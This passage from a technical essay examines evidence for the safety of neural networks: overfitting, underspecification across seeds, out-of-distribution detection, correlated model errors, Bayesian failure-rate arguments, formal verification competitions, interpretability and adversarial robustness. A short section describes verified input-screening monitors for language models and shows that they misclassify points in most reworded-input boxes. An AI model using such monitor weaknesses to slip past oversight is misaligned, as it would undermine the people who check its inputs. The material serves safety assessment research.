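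An ordinary network reaches the threshold when its number of weights roughly equals the number of examples times the number of outputs. With 4,000 example digits and ten classes, the threshold was 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. The 31-weight network, trained on the 620 examples that Fischer's rule would require, is far below its threshold, so the old advice was right for the networks it was written for. Belkin and colleagues also noted that training below the threshold is highly sensitive to the starting weights, which supports the Aston advice to train several times.

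Double descent is less revolutionary than it first appeared. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades before Belkin's work and reproduces it with a linear model. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that developers who follow normal practice, such as stopping training early, should not expect to see it. A network that fits its training data perfectly can still predict poorly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, where predictions remain good almost everywhere, from a tempered kind that clearly hurts accuracy and a catastrophic kind that ruins it. Developers can tell which has occurred only by testing on held-back data, as in 1997.

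The older kind of overfitting has returned in language models, which learn to predict the next token, or piece of text. When good text is scarce, developers train on the same text repeatedly. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes through the data. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds a penalty to the model's error on new text:

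penalty = P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a constant fitted to the results. For a model with twice as many parameters as distinct tokens, the penalty is therefore 2P for each pass after the first.

Larger models overfit faster according to this formula, but a smaller model trained for more passes over the same text is not necessarily better. In one comparison with 500 million tokens and equal computing budgets, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes predicted new text better than one with 700 million parameters trained for ten.

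Lovelace and colleagues cut P by about 70% with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) likewise found that the best weight decay for a 300-million-parameter model with limited text was 1.6, compared with the usual 0.1. Nabney and colleagues had recommended regularisation, which includes weight decay, for the same purpose.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

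D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that different training runs of a large network may not produce interchangeable networks, even if they reach about the same test score. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-back data. The developer then cannot use the test score to choose between them, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that fixes the starting weights.

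They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They also made 30 versions of a larger model called BiT, all starting from the same earlier training on a much bigger collection. They tested both groups on ordinary images, on distorted copies, and on ObjectNet, a collection showing familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

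| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on distorted ones, so a developer could not have used it to pick the networks that would handle distortion better.

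Another experiment found a problem similar to the sleep monitor's with unfamiliar recorders. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the versions gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera.

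The problem persists in more recent models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times with the same 460 hours of recordings. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points across runs on held-back recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The run with the best score on the familiar recordings had the worst score on the unfamiliar ones. All six runs started from identical weights, so the variation probably came from the order of the training examples. Using a larger and more varied set of 960 hours reduced the effect on most measures but did not remove it.

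Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, examined a property closer to a safety requirement. They trained ten networks to recognise digits, then used a program that tries to prove that no small change to a given image can alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. For one size of change, however, the program completed the proof for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The program stopped after five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't show that the network is fragile, but it leaves the developer without evidence that the network is robust for that image.

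One response is to train many networks and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this treats luck as a design method. However, a safety case concerns one delivered network, so a developer could reasonably choose it with one set of images and confirm its quality with another. This works when the networks rank similarly on both sets. Le and Cao measured this similarity by splitting their images in half and correlating the networks' rankings on the two halves. For the digits, the correlation was always above 0.96, so the best network on one half was likely to be good on the other. For photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

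Assessors can therefore infer little about a retrained network from the good record of an earlier version, even if the data, design and test score are unchanged. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

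### Whether the data represent the task

Nabney and colleagues wrote that data become part of the program, and that few objective tests can show whether they represent the problem. Deep networks have made it easier to measure how much unrepresentative data reduces accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and BiT's was 34 points lower.

Some of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet may be due to the choice of objects and not to the new settings. Only 113 of ImageNet's roughly thousand classes appear in ObjectNet, and they seem to be harder than average. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from those classes, compared with 16.0% of photographs from all classes. The distorted images do not have this problem because they are copies of the same test photographs, and ResNet-50's accuracy dropped even further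 on the pixelated and changed-contrast copies than on ObjectNet.

Held-out test data cannot reveal a flaw they share with the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink markings doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. Test images from the same clinics would have the same markings, so the classifier would pass. But the markings might be missing when the classifier is used to help with the diagnosis.

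This differs from underspecification because the misleading clue improves the test score, so every well-trained network will use it. In an underspecified problem, several clues fit the data equally well, and each training run may produce a network that relies on a different one. Developers can therefore look for the difference by training several networks and testing them under new conditions. If all the networks fail in the same way, the data probably contain a misleading clue and need to change. If only some fail, the same data can produce better networks, and the developer needs a further test or constraint to select them.

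D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which measure performance under conditions that an average score hides. A developer can report the score separately for each group of inputs, collect new data with a different instrument, or change one detail of an input that should not affect the output and check whether the output changes. The Aston assessors had no such list, though their question about different recorders amounts to the second test.

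A test set needs enough examples of each group. D'Amour and colleagues tested a classifier of skin conditions on about 4,000 images, only 109 of which showed one of the darker skin types. Even if the network had classified all 109 correctly, the 3/n rule would only have bounded its failure rate for those patients at about 2.8%, outside the SIL 2 range.

A larger test set also does not make the next network more predictable. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the statistical uncertainty about each network's result shrank by a factor of nine, but the variation between networks hardly changed.

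Stress tests improve on a single average, but they only cover conditions that someone has thought of. A team that never considers ink, for example, will not test without it. The 1997 complaint still applies here, because judging whether the list of conditions is complete takes knowledge of the application, which statistics don't provide.

### Why density fails for images

In 1994, Bishop proposed rejecting inputs from regions where the training data had low density. Deep generative models seemed to make this practical for images because they learn the density of very complicated data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018).

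They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the density it gave to photographs of house numbers. They expressed density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389, so the model gave a higher density to house numbers than to new pictures of the kind it was trained on. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. No threshold on density could have rejected the house numbers without also rejecting nearly all the animals and vehicles.

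Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, as did Glow with other pairs of collections. The effect was not symmetrical, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues later suggested, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), that the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If each of d independent values follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, where every value is zero. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre averages d, so with 3,072 dimensions nearly all samples lie between about 53 and 58 units from the centre. An input of all zeros would look nothing like the data, yet its density would be about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical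 sample.

This problem barely arises in one dimension because samples often fall near the centre, which is why the density check worked in the earlier engine temperature example.

The same calculation suggests why house numbers score so well. If another collection has the same mean as the training data but half the standard deviation in each dimension, its samples lie closer to the centre, and their log densities are higher by an average of 0.54 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a restricted version of Glow and likewise attributed the difference partly to the variances of the two collections. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the general tendency as a preference for data that are "simpler" than the training set.

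Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether an input's density is typical of the training data, flagging densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. This caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, though not all. It cannot catch an unfamiliar image whose density is typical. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommended reducing the number of dimensions before looking for novel data. This brings the problem closer to the one Bishop solved, but risks discarding whatever made the input unusual.

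None of this undermines a density check on an engine with a handful of sensors. But for a camera, a developer cannot assume that a good model of the data will also detect unfamiliar inputs well. The detector needs separate tests, with foreign inputs that it was not designed around. The network's reported confidence cannot replace the detector, as the retinal networks' results on the new camera show.

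### Deep networks that fail together

The Sheffield group found that networks which differed only in their starting weights failed on nearly the same inputs. The ImageNet results allow a rough check of this for deep networks. Each ResNet-50 run was right on 75.9% of images, and two runs gave different answers on 16.0%. Two runs must disagree whenever exactly one is right, so exactly one is right on at most 16.0% of images, and both are wrong on at least 16.1%. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on only 5.8%. Each run therefore fails on at least two-thirds of the images that the other gets wrong.

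The overlap is even greater for BiT. Both networks in a pair fail on at least 10.6% of images, compared with the 1.9% expected if their failures were independent, so they share at least three-quarters of their mistakes. These networks are more accurate, and they also shared most of their training.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models, including models from different companies, choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or basic design, and also when they were individually more accurate. If the link with accuracy continues, better models will be less useful as checks on one another.

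Models can give the same wrong answer by chance or because of the question. Two models that pick at random among three wrong options will agree a third of the time, and a plausible wrong option raises that rate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers to the same question coincide. Only agreement above that level suggests that two particular models are unusually alike. The raw rate of agreement still matters for a safety argument, because a vote fails whether the models share a flaw or the question is misleading.

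*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried such a vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The comparison slightly favours the single model, since nobody could know which was best until they had marked the answers. But Partridge and Yates also found in 1997, using printed letters, that a simple majority did worse than the best network.

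At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's mistakes fell under Sharkey and Sharkey's Level 3, where the right answer is present but outnumbered. To correct those mistakes, a combination method would need to recognise the right answer without relying on how many models gave it.

Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have errors of equal size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 42% when the errors are independent, by about 32% when the correlation is 0.2, and by only 8% when it is 0.77. Part of the correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes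 all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, but this is also true of human forecasters.

The early researchers were right that diversity has to be measured rather than assumed. Sharkey and Sharkey's remedy of giving networks different kinds of input looks more promising than buying models from different suppliers.

### Arguing for a failure rate

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, returned to the Aston idea that networks suit a probabilistic safety case. They defined the quantity of interest as the network's error under its operational profile, which gives the probability Op(x) of meeting each input x in service:

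G = Σₓ [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × Op(x)

If a network acts on demand and every wrong answer is dangerous, G is the probability of failure that IEC 61508 limits. G depends on how often each operating condition occurs. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.1% of daylight images and 5% of night images. If 2% of demands come at night, G is 0.0020, which is within SIL 2. If 30% come at night, G is 0.0157, and the same network qualifies only for SIL 1.

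Zhao and colleagues argue that evidence from development gives assessors some initial confidence in the network, and that failure-free operation then increases it. They calculate the increase using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can justify. The conservative version requires only a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000", and uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with it.

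In a simple case, the result can be worked out by hand. Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let r be the larger failure probability that the safety case has to rule out. In the worst case, a good network fails with probability exactly ε and a bad one with a probability just above r, because these are the hardest to tell apart. After n tests without failure, the confidence that the failure probability is no more than r is at least

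θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and r = 0.001, a developer needs about 830 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule. With θ = 0.5, the number is about 3,270, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed. The method gives process evidence a definite place in the argument, unlike Kurd and Kelly's preference for product evidence. However, the reduction in testing depends on whether θ = 0.9 was justified.

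Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this initial confidence could come from proofs like those Le and Cao attempted. Suppose an input is a single number, and a program proves that the network's answer stays constant within a small interval around each of many test inputs. If the answers at those inputs are correct and the intervals cover 99.99% of the cases that arise in service, the failure probability is at most 0.0001. This bound holds only if the proof program has no faults and the right answer does not change within an interval. Assessors express their doubts about such assumptions by setting θ below 1. Zhao and colleagues admit that choosing θ rigorously is still an open problem.

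Coverage is just as difficult, because the number of proofs needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as can the amount of data needed for a density check. The proofs must also be about the delivered network itself, because in Le and Cao's results, the share of images with a completed proof differed by as much as 83 percentage points between networks developed by the same procedure.

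The framework also divides a network's error into three parts and links each to a stage of development. Bayes error is what no classifier could avoid, for instance because experts disagree about the right label, as they did with sleep recordings. Approximation error comes from choosing a design that cannot represent the best classifier. Estimation error comes from training that fails to find the best network the design allows. Zhao and colleagues hoped that good development might eventually justify some confidence that approximation and estimation error are zero, and cited research on training methods that find a global minimum.

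That hope looks too optimistic. Those methods minimise the error on the training data, but the safety case concerns the error in service. Choromanska and colleagues found that searching for the global minimum was often pointless because it led to overfitting, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks with equal scores can perform very differently under new conditions. Successful training therefore doesn't tell a developer how large the estimation error will be in service.

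Zhao and colleagues limited their framework to networks that do not change after installation, and left case studies for later. They pointed to research that might relax its assumptions, including methods for a changed operational profile and for a system that replaces an older one and is thought to be better than it. The second method would let some of a network's record carry over to its retrained version. Little of the record could carry over for the speech model that Ginjala and colleagues retrained, because the version that looked best on familiar recordings failed most on unfamiliar ones.

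## Deep networks and the diagnoses about analysis, constraint and learning in service

For a highly critical network, Kurd and Kelly wanted an analysis of the units and weights as well as a failure rate. Deep networks have far too many units and weights for anyone to analyse by hand, but researchers have automated part of the work. They use verification programs to try to prove that a network's output stays within a stated limit for every input in a region. They also use interpretability methods to try to describe a network's internal computation in terms people can understand.

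### Checking a whole region of inputs

Most verification programs work best on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, a), where a is its weighted sum, so it gives zero when the sum is negative and passes the sum on unchanged otherwise. Two of them are enough for a version of the coolant valve controller:

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), with x = (T − 60)/20

The valve stays closed up to 60 °C, then opens steadily and is fully open from 80 °C upward. The safety requirement was an opening of at least 0.8 from 80 to 100 °C (x between 1 and 2).

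Interval analysis bounds each unit separately. The first unit's value lies between 1 and 2 and the other's between 0 and 1, so the calculated opening lies between 0 and 2. The true opening is 1 throughout, but the calculated range doesn't prove the requirement because it combines the first unit's value at 80 °C with the other unit's value at 100 °C.

One remedy is to cut the region into slices. In a slice of width 0.2, the calculated opening cannot fall below 0.8, so five slices complete the proof. But when every input is sliced, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of SCANN's rules.

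A better remedy uses the shape of the ReLU. Between 80 and 100 °C both sums are at least zero, so both units pass them on unchanged and

u = x − (x − 1) = 1

If a region includes the point where a unit switches on, the program splits the problem in two. To prove that the opening never exceeds 1 from 60 to 100 °C, it checks that u = x, with x at most 1, when the second unit is off, and that u = 1 when it is on. Each further undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could require about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical programs depend on ruling out most cases without examining them.

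### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scored five possible advisories.

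Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It stores the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and allows these values to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function while it searches for an input that violates the property. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting that unit repeatedly. Katz and colleagues often found that only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

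| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 | All proved |
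| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks strongly favoured repeating their previous advisory, so the mistake was in the property. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the plan was to retrain the network. The engineers could compare the network's answer with a definite one from the table, which most network developers cannot do.

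### What the programs could prove in 2026

An annual competition tracks progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 programs and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 questions in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on seven of the sets.

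| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
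| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. In 2017 Reluplex needed 2.7 hours on average for each of its 41 proofs of the first property. In 2026 three programs answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They ran on more powerful hardware, but the algorithms have also changed.

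The overall figure of 94% is harder to interpret, because it depends on which questions people submitted. Nearly a third of the questions concerned the tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN answered all of those and 91% of the rest. Some contributors removed easy questions, and others chose questions that a verifier had already failed to answer.

A network's operations can be an obstacle as well as its size. α,β-CROWN proved everything asked about the 138-million-parameter network, where some questions allowed changes to a single pixel. It left more than a third of the questions about the much smaller transformers unanswered. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter language model, is about 7,000 times as large as the largest network in the competition.

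An assessor would also have to trust the verification program. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once. Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months with an AI programming tool, came second and made no such errors.

Some errors could have escaped notice. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may have been right, but the contributors had removed questions for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warned that the set might therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal of requiring each program to output its proof would help, because a separate, simpler program could then check it.

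### Safe near one input, or safe everywhere

Many of the image questions ask about local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, with radius δ, if every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each component receives the same label:

max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ implies label(x′) = label(x)

This proof covers one small box of images. Each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph can range from 0 to 1, and a typical radius is 2/255, so the box contains about one part in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ of all possible images. Nearly all the others are meaningless noise, but no formula separates the noise from the pictures a camera might take. A thousand such proofs therefore support a claim about a thousand photographs and their close neighbours. The developer has to argue from statistics again to extend that claim to the network's behaviour in service.

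The York criterion G2, which concerns the safety of the network's whole mapping, needs properties tied to hazards. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) gives a good example: a network that predicts motion on a highway must never suggest moving to the right lane if another vehicle is on the right. An engineer can write this condition as a set of inequalities when the inputs are measured positions and speeds, but nobody can write "a vehicle is on the right" as limits on the pixel values of a camera image.

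One set of problems in the 2026 competition tries to avoid this difficulty by attaching a second network, which generates an image of the road from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly from the image throughout a region of those five numbers. α,β-CROWN answered 20 of the 21 questions. However, the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so they don't cover a kind of glare it never learned to produce.

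Proofs can cover a small controller's whole range of operation. The safety certificates in the table cover every state within stated bounds, and each problem combines the controller with a model of the system it controls. The program has to show that safe states satisfy the constraints and that the controller never takes the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. Such proofs address feedback between a controller and its inputs, which the York list of faults barely addressed. Sasaki and colleagues reported in 2026 on a separate competition for such closed loops. The proof still depends on an accurate model of the plant, so a worn coolant pump would invalidate it.

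Even a simple controller can have a property that is hard to prove for all inputs. Katz and colleagues defined global robustness using two copies of a network. If the copies' inputs differ by at most δ, their outputs must differ by at most ε. The valve controller's limit on the change in opening per degree is a property of this kind. Two copies have twice as many ReLUs, and the comparison covers all inputs instead of one small box, so in 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

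Modern verifiers therefore provide much of the evidence Kurd and Kelly wanted for G2 when a network has few inputs and the hazards are known. They can do this without readable weights, which is more than the York researchers expected of ordinary networks. But they check only the properties people specify. If an engineer never considered that the tank's contents could solidify, the verifier would correctly prove that the valve opens far enough but would not warn that it opens too far.

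### What researchers recover from inside language models

Interpretability is closer to the York idea of reading a network to discover hazards. Units in a large language model usually respond to several unrelated things, so naming them one by one, as in the York lifecycle, does not work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead trained a replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The replacement has 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the answer to a particular prompt.

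The graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real and affects the answer. But the graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas, so a rule such as "find the state, then its capital" omits part of the mechanism.

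The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they presented their examples as success cases. Even in these, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement did not reproduce the original model exactly, so each graph included uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference. The replacement also left out attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, and treated each prompt's attention pattern as fixed.

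Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the prompt rather than from error nodes, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the answer. Replacement is the share of complete paths from the prompt to the answer that avoid error nodes, which makes it more demanding on long paths. If every node receives 80% of its input from features or the prompt, completeness is 80%, but replacement for paths with three such steps is only 51% (0.8³).

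Neither score means what fidelity meant for Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules, because one set of those rules covered the whole task, while an attribution graph covers one prompt. A complete graph for one prompt gives no guarantee about the next. The scope can be even narrower in image generators. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), one of its graphs explains a single feature at one position and one step of generation, not a whole image.

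*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the logical rules of the York lifecycle by separating the connections in a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates. This matters for hazard analysis because the usual experiment, disabling a component and watching the output, can miss OR gates. If either of two rules can switch on the heater, disabling just one leaves the heater on, so an engineer who only disabled them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The paper's method also restores parts of a disrupted network, which would reveal that either rule is enough.

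Automation reduces the labour of analysis but does not fill its gaps. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that traces a circuit, groups its parts and writes a description of each group. A person would need about 500 working years to review 30 million features at two minutes each, so some automation is essential. But ADAG keeps only neurons whose influence exceeds a threshold. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) similarly adds the most important connections until it reaches a set number. Such methods might drop the ten weak links that together started the heater in the earlier example.

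An engineer could still use these graphs to find hazards. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their methods can sometimes reveal concerning reasoning that is not clear from the model's responses. A hazard analyst could turn such a discovery into a requirement and a test. But the graphs cannot support the claim that no dangerous mechanism exists, a claim that a safety case based on a reviewed set of rules would at least try to make.

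### Small changes with large effects

The York list of failures included an output that jumps during a series of inputs. The modern counterpart is the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a network changes its answer to a wrong one. A ReLU network's scores never jump, because the function is continuous, but they can change so steeply that a very small change in the input switches the chosen label.

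The number of inputs explains much of this. Take a score that is a simple weighted sum of 3,072 colour values, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the score changes it by

3,072 × 0.1 × 2/255 = 2.41

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is 0.04. A tester who adds random noise to photographs could therefore run thousands of tests without coming near the worst case, which is 55 times the typical effect.

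Networks can learn to resist such changes. For the 2026 competition, one contributor supplied six image classifiers that used the best available methods for making robustness provable. The researchers ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table gives the results for four of the networks. The upper limit in the last column assumes that every unfinished proof would have succeeded.

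| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Correct and provably robust | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |

So even in the best row, at least a quarter of the images are either already misclassified or would be after some tiny change. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has fewer proofs of robustness, because the program ran out of time on 14% of its images. It may well be more robust, but a safety case could not rely on this.

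Developers can also train networks to withstand known attacks without trying to make their robustness provable. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. One of the competition's problem sets illustrates this with planted counterexamples that standard searches would struggle to find. A simple program that relied on such a search found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

These figures describe the worst case within a box, which is the right measure if someone may tamper with the input. Dirt on a lens isn't chosen to do the most damage, so a safety case that doesn't consider tampering can reasonably give less weight to rare inputs that the network gets wrong. But a correct answer on one photograph is still not evidence about every similar photograph. The traffic-sign networks classified up to 96% of German test images correctly, yet no program proved robustness for any of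 the 45 questions about them.

### Building limits into the network

SCANN guaranteed a range for its output by limiting each of its rules. A deep network can have the same guarantee without any rules. If z is the network's raw output and g is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1, the designer can calculate the final output as

y = L(x) + [H(x) − L(x)] × g(z)

Here L and H are the lowest and highest safe outputs for the input x. For the cooling fan at 60 °C, where the limits were 36 and 42, z = 0 gives a speed of 39, and no value of z takes the speed outside that range. Training can change any weight freely, and adding inputs does not multiply the number of rules. Engineers still have to work out L and H, and the guarantee still fails if the thermometer sticks.

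Constraints on the shape of the function have greater drawbacks. A developer can make an output rise with its inputs by forbidding negative weights after the input, as in the logistic version of the valve controller. With ReLUs, however, this rule allows only functions whose slope stays the same or increases. The two-unit controller uses a weight of −1 to level off at 80 °C, so the rule would forbid it even though its output never falls. The developer can use other units, or train without the rule and use a verifier to prove that the output never falls. Ordinary training may not produce this property. In 2026, one set of 50 checks for monotonicity in collision-avoidance networks found a counterexample in every case.

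Training image classifiers to be robust lowers their accuracy. The competition's robust classifiers were trained with a method that accounts for calculated output bounds as well as ordinary errors. When the permitted change rose from 2/255 to 8/255, the standard network's accuracy on unchanged photographs fell from 83.5% to 57.2%. Networks trained without this requirement exceed 95% on the same collection. The guarantee is also narrower than SCANN's, because it applies to particular images.

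A monitor can leave the network unconstrained and reject its answer when something looks wrong, much as a safety bag would. One possible monitor would accept an answer only with a completed proof of local robustness. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it would reject about one in five correct answers, and some proofs would take too long to be used in a moving vehicle. It would also accept a wrong answer if that answer was robust.

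Monitors for language systems can be networks themselves. One proposal is to use small verified networks to screen inputs before they reach a larger model. One sentence classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another deals with medical queries. To test this approach, rewordings of each sentence with the same meaning were converted into lists of 30 numbers, and the network was checked on every point in the box surrounding them. It misclassified at least one point in 61% of the 1,080 boxes, although its training had included attacks inside such boxes. Many points in a box may correspond to no sentence, so this doesn't mean that 61% of the rewordings would get through, but the monitor still lacks the proof that was meant to justify it.

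Designers of controllers with a few inputs therefore give up less for safety than early designers did. They no longer have to choose between four readable rules and an unexplained network, because they can prove limits on a network with thousands of weights. For images and language, designers still have to give up a lot, and they get a guarantee only near selected inputs.

### Learning after installation

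When the valve controller learned a winter setting at 60 °C, it lost its safe setting at 80 °C. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens in deep networks for the same reason.

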